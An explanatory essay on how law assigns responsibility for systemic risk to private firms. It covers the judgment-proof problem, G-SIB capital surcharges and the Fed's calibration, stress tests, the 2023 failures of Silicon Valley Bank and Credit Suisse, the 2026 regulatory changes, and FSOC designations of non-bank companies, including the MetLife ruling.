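# Assigning responsibility for systemic risk to private firms, in finance, medicines, other hazardous sectors and general-purpose AI

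## What it means to make a firm responsible for a systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure will spread through or damage a whole system or society, not just the firm where it began and that firm's customers. The term comes from finance, where the collapse of one bank can cause others to fail and cut off credit to ordinary businesses. Legislators have since applied it to large online platforms and to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Medicines, nuclear power and aviation can also endanger large numbers of people, though these dangers usually go by other names. In all these fields, private firms run the activity and know most about it, while outsiders may suffer much of the harm. The law has to divide responsibility for the danger between the firm and the state.

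### How finance defines the term

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the chance that a whole system, rather than just one of its components, will suffer a "breakdown". It shows up as correlation among most or all of the parts, as when bank failures cluster in one country or across several. A commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta called this probably the best definition to date but criticized "breakdown" as vague. For instance, it is hard to say whether the run on the British bank Northern Rock in the 2007–2008 crisis amounted to a risk of systemic breakdown.

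EU law also defines systemic risk by its consequences. Article 2(c) of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system, covers "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy of the Union or of a member state. *Systemic Risk*, by the legal scholar Schwarcz (2008), describes how a shock, such as the failure of a market or institution, sets off a chain of further failures or of significant losses to financial institutions, which makes capital more expensive or scarcer. Schwarcz excludes ordinary market downturns, which he calls systematic risk, a kind that affects nearly every investor and that investors cannot avoid by diversifying.

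How systemic risk is defined affects public spending. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, the economist Taylor wanted a definition precise enough to limit bailouts, because the government would have no reason to intervene in a failure that fell outside it.

Drug, nuclear and aviation law rarely use the term "systemic risk". They cover severe harm to many people, without requiring proof that a system broke down. Writers who call a nuclear accident systemic may be borrowing from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), for example, lists a definition written to compare a reactor accident with a market crash. The EU's AI Act defines the term differently, covering only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

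### Chain reactions, common failures and harmful products

"Systemic risk" can refer to a failure that spreads from one firm to others, a failure that many firms suffer in the same way, or a single product that harms a population. People often conflate the three, but the firm's role in each is different.

In a chain reaction, Bank A fails to repay Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and B then fails to repay Bank C. Kaufman and Scott doubted that this happens often. One of their main examples was Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American bank when it failed in 1984, with assets of more than $32 billion. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits there or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, so no other bank lost anything. The staff of a congressional committee calculated that, without this protection, 27 banks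 would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss from the failure, and none would have if creditors had lost ten cents.

Those figures count only direct debts, but distress also spreads through prices. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large borrowings, nearly defaulted in 1998. Schwarcz recounts that Federal Reserve officials feared its trading partners would all close out their positions at once, drive prices down sharply and freeze some credit markets for days. The officials therefore brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. Historians disagree about the role of contagion in the 1930s. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures in the Depression to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that mainly blames the banks' own weaknesses.

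A regulator can try to prevent a chain reaction by making the first firm in it safer, but when many firms fail for the same reason there may be no such firm. Banks that have all lent against the same kind of property will all lose money when its price drops, even if they owe each other nothing. Crockett (2000), speaking as head of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* that costly crises come more often from common exposures like these than from the collapse of one institution. American banking history fits this fairly well. Kaufman and Scott found that trouble at one bank did spill over, but almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures. Each bank in such a group adds a little to the crisis but none causes it alone, so a court has no obvious defendant.

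A harmful product is easier to trace. A drug with a side effect that shows up only after millions of people have taken it can injure a population without affecting any other drug company. The harm is widespread because the drug sold well, and the victims know who made it and can, in principle, sue. General-purpose AI models could do harm by more than one of these routes. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of a single model on which hundreds of other products depend from the simultaneous failure of several models trained on similar data.

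### Five tasks that a law can hand out

For any kind of harm, "making the firm responsible" covers at least five tasks: assessing the risk, setting the acceptable level, preventing harm, checking the evidence, and paying for harm. A law can give each task to a different party. In road traffic, for example, highway engineers study how often and how badly cars crash on a stretch of road, and the legislature decides what speed is acceptable there. The driver prevents harm by keeping to the limit and maintaining the brakes, and a licensed garage checks that the brakes work. After a crash, the driver's insurer pays. When Shavell (1986) wrote *The Judgment Proof Problem*, most American states already required car owners to buy liability insurance, and some had public funds to compensate victims when a driver at fault could not pay.

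A driver does only one of the five tasks in this scheme, though most people would call the driver responsible for driving safely. Firms can be in the same position. A company that must assess its own risk does not necessarily get to decide how much risk is acceptable. Another may owe damages after an accident without having shown its evidence to anyone beforehand. If a law assigns the last task to nobody, the victims bear the losses.

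### Harm that costs more than the firm is worth

A firm will do some of this work unprompted, since it does not want to fail. It will usually do too little, because part of the danger is an externality, meaning harm that an activity does to people outside the firm and its contracts. In a financial collapse, these people include workers who lose their jobs at companies that never dealt with the failed bank. Schwarcz compares this to an overgrazed common pasture, because each firm keeps the gain from taking more risk while the harm from the instability falls on a much wider group. Even if all the firms could act together, they might not prevent all the harm, since so much of it falls outside the industry.

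The state can regulate a firm before harm occurs or hold it liable afterwards. Regulation uses rules, licences and inspections that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. Liability lets the injured sue, and the prospect of paying gives the firm a reason to take care. Under strict liability the firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law required. With strict liability, no official has to know which precaution is best, because a firm that expects to pay for all the harm will look for it.

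Liability works only if the firm can pay. According to Shavell (2005), a party whose assets cover the harm it might do will take the right amount of care and will engage in the activity only if the benefits exceed the expected harm. A party that cannot pay the full damages for which it could be liable is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little.

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs an activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The expected cost per year is each loss multiplied by its probability.

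| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected loss to the firm | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The precaution costs $200 million and averts $500 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But the firm can lose no more than the $50 billion it has, so it treats a trillion-dollar disaster like a $50 billion one, and the precaution would save it only $25 million. The firm would have to be worth $400 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

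More generally, in Shavell's model a firm spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), the harm is *L* and the firm's assets are *y*. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as low as possible, but a firm that is concerned only with its average outcome minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It stops spending when one more dollar of care would cut its own expected loss by only a dollar. In the example, *L* is twenty times *y*, so that dollar would have averted $20 of expected harm.

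The cap on losses also distorts the choice of whether to run the activity. Our firm will go ahead if its yearly profit exceeds $50 million, but the activity costs other people an expected $1 billion a year. Even with the precaution, care and harm together cost $700 million.

A negligence rule gives the firm a somewhat stronger incentive to take care. If the courts treat the precaution as the required standard, a firm that adopts it owes nothing after an accident, so adopting it removes the firm's whole $50 million expected loss instead of half. That is still less than the precaution's $200 million cost, but the firm now needs to be worth only $200 billion, half as much as before, for the precaution to pay for itself. But a careful firm then pays nothing towards the $500 million of expected harm that remains each year, so it may run the activity when it should not.

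Shavell considered the possible remedies and found all of them imperfect. Compulsory insurance looks best in theory. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the firm would spend $200 million on the precaution to get the discount. It would never buy such cover voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $50 million. But the scheme works only if an insurer can find $1 trillion and can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If the insurer can't tell, there is no discount, and the firm has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because its own assets are now safe.

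The other remedies also have gaps. A minimum asset requirement excludes firms that could pay the expected cost of their activity but not the cost of the worst case. Safety regulation applies before an accident, but it depends on officials knowing what to require, and it does not make firms pay for the harm that remains. Fines, like damages, are limited by what those fined can pay, and Pommey (2026) models firms whose members cannot afford the regulator's penalties. Managers may fear prison even when their company has nothing left to lose, but Shavell counts criminal punishment as costly to society too.

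### Risks that no single firm can see

The firm in the example knows its odds. When the danger comes from how firms interact, a firm may be unable to know its odds, because they depend on what its competitors, lenders and customers will do under pressure.

This is the reason for the distinction between microprudential regulation, which aims at the soundness of individual financial firms, and macroprudential regulation, which aims at the stability of the financial system. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of securities, where a microprudential supervisor examines each security separately and a macroprudential supervisor examines how the whole portfolio performs. The two aims can conflict. A bank that lends more cautiously in a recession is acting sensibly, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and more borrowers default, including the cautious bank's own. Selling assets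 as their prices fall has a similar effect. A bank that takes market prices and other firms' conduct as given could miss these effects even if it assessed its own risks honestly.

Crockett criticised the idea that the system is safe if every firm in it is sound. He argued that trying to prevent every failure is too ambitious, since an occasional failure does little damage and a guarantee against failure weakens market discipline. It may also achieve too little, because steps that each protect one firm can together harm all of them. Borio adds that a macroprudential regulator has to track how risk builds up over time as well as how it is spread across firms.

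A Bank of England exercise (2024) shows the blind spot fairly directly. The Bank presented around 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, with a hypothetical market shock lasting ten business days and asked each what it would do. It held several rounds to trace how the firms' answers affected one another. Many of the non-banks expected to raise extra cash through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds or other securities. The banks had the capacity to lend but intended to tighten their terms, and in general would not have provided the additional loans. Each plan was reasonable on its own, but the non-banks were counting on loans that the banks did not generally intend to make. Together, the firms' reactions made the initial shock worse, and the sterling corporate bond market had far more sellers than buyers.

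A made-up scenario is poor evidence of how bad the next crisis will be. It is better evidence that firms misjudge each other, since the participants were describing their own intentions. Even that evidence calls for some caution, because firms may check such projections less strictly than their mandatory reports, according to Banque de France and the Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 governments.

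According to the same report, participants in the British exercise later revised their assumptions about what others would do in a crisis. So a firm can learn about this kind of risk once someone has put the question to all the firms at once. A single bank cannot make its rivals and customers disclose their plans, which is a strong reason to give this part of the assessment to a public body. In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board gathers the information, ranks the risks, and issues warnings and recommendations, but leaves it to others to act on them.

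## Capital surcharges on large banks

A large bank's failure can do more damage than its owners could pay for, so regulators try to make it less likely. They identify the banks whose collapse would do the most harm and require each to hold extra capital, called a surcharge, on top of what an ordinary bank must hold. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), where finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate policy, first named a group of "global systemically important banks" in November 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), and updates the list every November. Listed banks also face rules on loss-absorbing debt, planning for their own failure and supervision, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

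### How a bank gets its score

The scoring method comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards. It has five equally weighted categories. A bank's score in each category depends on its share of the activity of all large international banks, with a 1 percent share earning 20 points. An invented bank might score as follows.

| Category | What it covers | Bank's share | Points |
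|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, securities and other exposures | 4% | 80 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, securities issued | 3% | 60 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody and underwriting, which clients may struggle to get elsewhere | 5% | 100 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities for trading or sale | 2% | 40 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and debts across borders | 3% | 60 |
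| Total | | | 340 |

The score is in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 340 means an average share of 3.4 percent. Most categories combine several indicators. The Basel Committee publishes thirteen, while the current American rule has twelve. Substitutability can contribute no more than 100 points, so the invented bank could double its share of the world's payments, custody and underwriting without scoring any higher in that category.

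A bank with 130 points or more joins the list. The surcharge is 1 percent for scores of 130 to 229 and rises by half a point with each further 100 points, to 2.5 percent at 430 to 529. The next bucket, for higher scores, has a surcharge of 3.5 percent but is empty. Our bank is in the third bucket, so its surcharge is 2 percent. The percentage applies to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and securities count for more. If that total is $1 trillion, the bank needs an extra $20 billion of shareholders' money. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

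Because the score is a share, it does not change when all large banks grow at the same rate. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, by the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, defends this feature on the grounds that growth matched by every other bank in an expanding economy does not signal more systemic risk. That is reasonable when banks grow with the economy. In a credit boom, though, the scores would not show whether banks were all taking on the same exposures, which is the danger Crockett stressed.

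### How much extra capital

In *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, explains how it chose its surcharges. Its main argument is that a chance of failure that would be tolerable at an ordinary bank may be too high at one whose failure would hurt everybody else. It also expected surcharges to offset the cheap funding a bank gets if lenders believe the government will rescue it, and to encourage banks to shrink.

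To quantify this, the Fed compared each listed bank with a "reference bank" that is large but not systemically important. If the listed bank's failure would do *H* times as much harm, the two banks impose the same expected harm only when the listed bank is 1/*H* as likely to fail. For example, a bank whose failure would do twice as much harm must be half as likely to fail.

To find how much capital achieves this, Federal Reserve staff took the returns of the 50 largest American bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and looked at the worst 5 percent. The best fit was *y* = 2.18 ln(*x*) − 4.36, where *x* is the percentile and *y* the return. This gives a loss over a year of about 4.4 percent of risk-weighted assets at the 1st percentile and about 5.9 percent at the 0.5th percentile.

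A bank fails, in this model, when losses push its capital down to some fixed failure point. Under the fitted line, the chance of such a loss falls exponentially as capital rises, and each extra percentage point of capital removes about 37 percent of the remaining chance. A surcharge of *s* points multiplies the chance of failure by e^(−*s*/*b*), where *b* is 2.18. Setting this equal to 1/*H* gives

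*s* = *b* ln(*H*).

The failure point and the capital that all banks must hold both cancel out of the result, so the Fed could set the surcharge without deciding how often any bank should be allowed to fail. Each doubling of *H* adds about 1.5 percentage points to the surcharge.

The Fed assumed that harm is proportional to score. *H* is then the bank's score divided by the reference bank's, so *H* depends on which reference bank one picks. The Fed considered four kinds of reference bank and found all of them at least conceptually plausible. For our invented bank, they give these results.

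| Reference bank | Its score | *H* | Surcharge for a score of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 113 | 10.3% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 14.8 | 5.9% |
| The highest-scoring American bank off the list | 51 | 6.7 | 4.1% |
| A hypothetical bank exactly on the cut-off line | 130 | 2.6 | 2.1% |

The Fed chose 130, which gave the lowest surcharges, partly because it matched the international standard. The statistical uncertainty in *b* matters much less than this choice. The 99 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 2.4, which would put the last figure between 1.8 and 2.3 percent. So the formula shows how surcharges should rise from one bank to the next, but their general level is a policy choice.

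The Federal Reserve acknowledged that its loss data were biased in both directions. The data understate losses because government rescues in 2007–2008 prevented some, and because banks drop out of the sample when they fail, so their last losses are missing. The data may also overstate future risk, since later reforms should have made large losses rarer. The Fed assumed that these biases "roughly cancel each other out", which nobody can verify. It also thought that harm probably grows faster than a bank's score, because a larger forced sale of assets depresses prices more. Its surcharges were therefore probably too low, in its view. Staff considered weighing the costs and benefits to the whole economy instead, but the Fed found that the results of every available method depended heavily on the assumptions used.

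American banks must also calculate a second score. It replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from large lenders who can soon ask for it back. For the other categories, it multiplies the bank's own dollar amounts by fixed coefficients. The bank must meet whichever surcharge is higher. On 2014 data, JPMorgan Chase scored 473 by the international method and 857 by the second, for surcharges of 2.5 and 4.5 percent.

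### Stress tests, loss-absorbing debt and resolution plans

Under the surcharge, the bank decides little about the risk. It reports its figures, the authorities use them to calculate a score and set the surcharge, and the bank then raises the capital or sheds business. Preventing harm is the only one of the five tasks that the bank handles alone, and it has wide freedom in how to do so.

Stress tests divide the work in much the same way. Each year the Fed uses its own models and the banks' data to estimate what large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The projected fall in a bank's capital ratio helps to set a second buffer, of at least 2.5 percent. With its surcharge, a 2.5 percent buffer and the basic minimum of 4.5 percent, the hypothetical bank would need 9 percent in total, or $90 billion. In the 2025 test the projected fall across all banks was 1.8 percentage points,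 down from 2.8 the year before, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The Fed calculates these losses largely bank by bank, so its test misses most of the reactions between firms that the Bank of England's exercise traced.

Capital may still run out, so listed banks must also issue bonds whose holders take losses when the bank fails. The authorities can cancel the bonds or convert them into shares, which gives the failed bank new capital without public money. The international minimum for capital and such debt together is 18 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $180 billion for our bank. Bondholders therefore bear part of the bank's own losses, but they pay nothing to a worker who loses a job in the recession that follows.

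The Financial Services Forum (2025) argues that banks with this debt deserve lower surcharges. It calculates that the debt makes failure 30 percent less likely and 10 percent less harmful, which leaves 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of the expected harm. Under the Fed's formula, that reduction would lower the surcharge by 2.18 × ln(1/0.63), or about one percentage point, which is roughly half of our bank's surcharge. Most of the reduction comes from the 30 percent drop in the likelihood of failure, which is hard to test because large banks seldom fail. Bondholders who expect a rescue also have little reason to restrain the bank.

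Resolution plans, or "living wills", require the bank to do more of the assessment itself. It has to explain how it could fail without bringing down others, and to identify which services must continue, which legal entities run them, and where cash would come from. American regulators then judge whether the plan is credible. If the bank does not repair a deficient plan, they can restrict its growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, which then had to revise them. The bank knows its own structure best, but it has a strong reason to be optimistic in its plan because regulators can make it restructure.

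### Two failures in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets and was not on the list of banks subject to the surcharge. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, against total equity of about $16 billion. The rules let it leave those losses out when calculating its capital, so it reported a healthy capital ratio of about 12 percent. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on March 10.

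A surcharge would hardly have helped, because one percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets was roughly $1 billion, which was small compared with either the hidden losses or the withdrawals. The bank also had not yet gone through the Fed's stress test, which it was due to enter in 2024.

The government then treated the failure as systemic and protected all deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The FDIC charged other banks $16.3 billion, its estimate of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. So a bank below the threshold turned out to matter to the whole system. The Fed had foreseen this difficulty in 2015. One of its reasons for a minimum surcharge of 1 percent was that nobody can know exactly where the line between systemic and ordinary banks will lie when a bank fails.

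Credit Suisse was on the list, in the lowest bucket. At the end of 2022 it reported a capital ratio of 14.1 percent, well above its requirement, but after years of scandals and losses its customers had stopped trusting it. Deposits fell by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of that year, and another run began in March. On March 19 the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs of additional loans, half with a government guarantee, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. UBS gave up the guarantees in August, and the state lost no money on them.

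Part of the regime worked, in that private investors bore losses when the Swiss supervisor wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds. In October 2025, however, a Swiss court held that the write-off had been unlawful. The authorities had also prepared a resolution in which holders of other bonds would have become shareholders. An FSB review later called this an executable alternative, but a resolution plan helps only if officials are willing to use it during a panic, and the authorities chose the merger because they feared that resolution would spread the crisis.

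Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both met their capital requirements shortly before they collapsed. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital largely existed only on paper, so its failure is more relevant to how regulators measured capital than to how much they required. Credit Suisse is a harder case for the surcharge because customers ran from it even though its reported capital ratio was high. The Fed's formula assumes that a bank fails only when losses exhaust its capital, so it doesn't account for such a run.

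### How banks responded to the surcharge

If surcharges make systemic importance expensive, listed banks should try to reduce theirs. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, in *Does Regulation Only Bite the Less Profitable?* (2021), compared listed banks with similar banks outside the scheme and found that the less profitable listed banks lowered their systemic importance relative to those peers, while the more profitable kept growing in step with theirs. This makes sense, because a bank that earns enough from being large will accept the surcharge. The surcharge alone may not explain even these changes. Degryse and colleagues (2023) found that banks lent less to companies after joining the list, but attributed this mostly to stricter supervision.

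A bank can also respond more cheaply by shrinking only at year-end, because many indicators depend on a single day, December 31. Our bank, with 340 points, needs to lose 11 to drop to the next lower bucket, which it can do by cutting its share in the complexity category from 2 percent to 1.45 percent. If it closes out enough derivatives in December and rebuilds the position in January, its surcharge falls by half a percentage point, or $5 billion of capital, while it runs the same business for most of the year.

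Banks seem to do this. Berry, Khan and Rezende found in a 2020 Fed paper that the largest American banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by cutting derivatives. Behn and colleagues found similar year-end reductions at European banks in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022). When a bank withdraws for a few weeks to look less important, its score becomes less accurate, and firms that rely on it for short-term loans and derivatives may run short. Regulators can remove most of the incentive by averaging the indicators over the year, which the Basel Committee proposed in 2024.

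### The loosening of 2026

The FSB's list of November 25, 2026, has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list. Sixteen are in the first bucket, seven in the second, five in the third and only JPMorgan Chase in the fourth, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down one.

The American rules are changing much more. Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate in February that the Fed was considering changes to all four parts of its capital framework for large banks, including stress tests and the surcharge. The Fed published its surcharge proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), in March. The proposal responds to a defect in the second score, which inflation alone can raise because the score uses dollar amounts and fixed coefficients. Between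 the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight listed American banks' combined scores rose by 18 percent under this method and fell by 3 percent under the international one.

The Fed proposes to divide the coefficients for four of the five categories by 1.2, which turns 600 points in those categories into 500, and then to adjust them each year for growth in the economy, including inflation. The annual adjustment is easy to defend, because a bank that grows no faster than the economy has not become larger relative to it. The one-off cut is harder to defend, because the Fed derived it from the gap between the two scores and so treats the international score as the true measure of systemic importance. That score does not reflect growth common to all large banks, and the Fed's own figures show that since 2020 the American banks have grown faster than their earlier trend.

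Other parts of the proposal would make the scores more accurate. Certain year-end indicators would become averages of daily or monthly values, with the stated aim of discouraging temporary adjustments. Narrower bands would mean a smaller jump in required capital when a bank's score rises by a few points, so banks would gain less by trimming their scores.

Banks disagree about another proposed change. At present the Fed divides a bank's short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of such funding, after weighting, gets 140 points if its risk-weighted assets are $500 billion, but only 44 if they are $1.6 trillion. The proposal would base the score on the amount of funding, without dividing it by risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America object to the change, while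 Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support it. The Fed has the stronger argument, because it is hard to see why $200 billion of funding that can be withdrawn quickly should be less dangerous at a bank that also has more loans.

Those who want lower surcharges also point to improvements since 2015. The Financial Services Forum's *Five Questions for the Federal Reserve on the GSIB Surcharge* lists living wills, loss-absorbing debt and larger stocks of liquid assets, all of which should make failure rarer or less costly. They can also point to Walker (2026), who reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks now face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and that the gap is the widest on record. On December 1 Bowman said she expected the Fed to complete its wider capital rules for large banks this month, Schroeder (2026) reports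 in *Bowman*. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) adds that the surcharge rule is also near completion.

On September 30 the Fed finalized its stress-test changes, voting 6 to 1 to invite public comment every year on its scenarios and models and to average each bank's last two results (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging begins in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level, according to Bao (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Banks had sued over the secrecy of the models. Their complaint is fair, because a bank can hardly plan its capital or contest a mistake if it cannot see how the Fed calculated its result.

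However, a bank that knows the published models can move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. Waiting for public comment also causes delay. The Federal Reserve (2026) decided in February to leave the stress buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comment, so the 2026 test had no effect on banks' buffers. Barr, a Fed governor and the only dissenter in September, also dissented from the February decision, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that a formal comment process would make the tests stagnate. Averaging delays changes in the buffers too. If a bank's projected loss jumps from 3 points of capital to 5, its buffer will at first reflect only 4. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that averaging makes requirements less volatile but does not make banks less fragile.

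A 2026 rule also limits examiners' power to order a bank to fix a weakness before it has cost any money. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, proposed the rule in October 2025. Their proposal would allow formal criticism only for a breach of banking law or a practice that could be expected to cause material financial harm. Concerns about paperwork and internal procedures would become suggestions. The Fed gave its examiners similar instructions in late 2025.

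Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supporters of the rule say that such long lists make it harder to see the dangers that matter. But six of the findings, issued in late 2021 when the bank was profitable and growing fast, concerned how it managed its liquidity. The Fed's review of the failure, which Barr led, concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. If examiners must first show that material harm is likely, they could find it harder to raise such weaknesses while there is still time to fix them.

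## Deciding which non-bank financial companies are systemic

Capital surcharges apply only to banks, but several of the firms that spread the 2008 crisis were not banks in the legal sense. One was the insurer American International Group (AIG). It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against losses on bonds, and had to hand over more cash as collateral when those bonds lost value or its own credit rating fell. Another part of the group lent out securities in exchange for cash, which the borrowers could soon reclaim. From September 2007 AIG's swap customers demanded more and more collateral, and in 2008 the borrowers of its securities wanted their cash back too. The government rescued AIG in the largest bailout of a private company in American history. The Federal Reserve did not supervise AIG and knew little about it when the company asked for help, as Kress,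 McCoy and Schwarcz recount in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). (This is Daniel Schwarcz, not the Schwarcz who wrote *Systemic Risk*.)

### How the Council designates a company

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to look for dangers like this across the financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other voting members are the heads of the main federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. The Council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote. This official decision, called a designation, puts the company under extra duties.

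The Council must find, on one of two grounds, that the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The company's "material financial distress" could pose the threat, or its size, connections or mix of activities could do so even if it stayed healthy. For instance, a healthy company might hold so much of one kind of bond that its sales would sharply lower the price. The Council has only ever used the first ground.

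The law gives no formula for either ground, so the Council has to argue each case from ten listed factors. By contrast, regulators score large banks, and EU law counts users for online platforms and computing power for AI models. The ten factors include the company's size, its borrowing, its reliance on short-term funding and how much other firms would lose if it defaulted. The Council may also consider "any other risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate, a phrase that later became important in court.

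The Council reviews a company in two stages. It first makes a preliminary evaluation from public information and regulators' files, then votes on whether to examine the company in depth. After the in-depth examination, it can vote on a proposed designation and, once the company has had a chance to contest it, on a final one. The company can then sue, but to win it has to show that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a demanding standard.

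Once the Council has designated a company, the Fed supervises the whole group, including subsidiaries that no financial regulator watched closely before. It can require more capital and liquid assets, run stress tests and demand a living will. The designated companies never faced all of these requirements, because the Fed had still not finished its capital rules for them in 2019, after the last designation had ended.

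### What happened to the four companies

| Company | Designated | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | 2013 | The Council rescinded it in 2017, by 6 votes to 3 |
| GE Capital | 2013 | The Council rescinded it unanimously in 2016 |
| Prudential | 2013 | The Council rescinded it in late 2018 |
| MetLife | 2014 | A court overturned it in 2016, and the Council dropped its appeal in 2018 |

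GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is the best evidence that designation can work as a deterrent. It shrank by more than half and greatly simplified its business, and the Council removed its designation. Similarly, less profitable banks became less systemic after joining the surcharge list. But GE Capital is only one company, and nobody can say how much it would have shrunk without being designated.

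AIG also restructured, but less extensively, and critics thought the Council had released it too soon. Prudential neither shrank nor simplified itself much. According to Kress and colleagues, it correctly calculated that the Council would release it once President Trump's appointees had replaced enough of the members. A company could therefore escape designation by becoming less dangerous or, at much lower cost, by waiting for an election.

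International regulators retreated at about the same time. The Financial Stability Board had published a list of systemically important insurers since 2013, which included AIG, MetLife and Prudential. In 2017 it chose not to issue a new one, citing work on a method based on activities rather than individual firms.

### Why MetLife won

MetLife was the largest American life insurer and the only one of the four to sue, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016). The Council had argued that distress at MetLife could spread and that the company's complexity would make it slow and difficult to wind up. One of MetLife's arguments was that it was not the kind of financial company the law covered. Collyer (2016), the district judge in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rejected that argument but rescinded the designation because the Council had not kept to definitions in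 its own guidance.

According to a summary of the ruling by Simpson Thacher (2016), another law firm, one fault was that the Council had assumed MetLife would fail without assessing how likely that was. The Council had also listed other firms' exposures to MetLife without estimating how much they would lose, and the judge wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

The judge also faulted the Council for ignoring what designation would cost MetLife, holding that cost was among the "risk-related factors" the Council had to consider. Dechert explains in its account of the ruling that, without knowing the cost, the Council could not know whether designation would do significantly more harm than good.

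The Council could fix the first fault fairly easily, because an agency must apply the test it publishes but can openly change that test. The ruling on cost constrains the Council more because it rests on the statute, which the Council cannot rewrite. No higher court has decided whether the judge read the statute correctly, because the Council dropped its appeal after the change of administration.

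Jacob Lew, the Treasury Secretary at the time, complained that "the court imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted" (JD Supra, 2016). Kress and colleagues agree. They argue that Congress told the Council to ask what would happen if a company were in distress, and chose the word "could" so that the Council would act early. Years can pass between a designation and the first effective supervision, so it will be too late if the Council waits until a company looks likely to fail. Saying publicly that a company is likely to fail might also start a run.

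The judge's position is hard to fault on economic grounds. The $200 million precaution in the earlier example was worthwhile because the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster was 1 in 1,000. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, halving it would save an average of only $50 million a year, so a designation with the same cost and effect would cost more than it saved. It would break even at a chance of 1 in 2,500.

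Nobody can tell these probabilities apart. Kress and colleagues point out that very few non-banks had threatened the financial system before 2008, so there is almost no record to base estimates on. A company's distress becomes systemic only when the rest of the system is already weak, so the forecaster must also predict a crisis, including how lenders will behave when frightened. The Fed avoided this problem when it set bank surcharges because its formula only compared one bank with another, whereas a cost-benefit test needs the probability itself.

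The ruling's main effect is therefore to put the burden of proof on the Council, which has to supply evidence about an event that has hardly ever happened. If it cannot, the company stays outside the regime.
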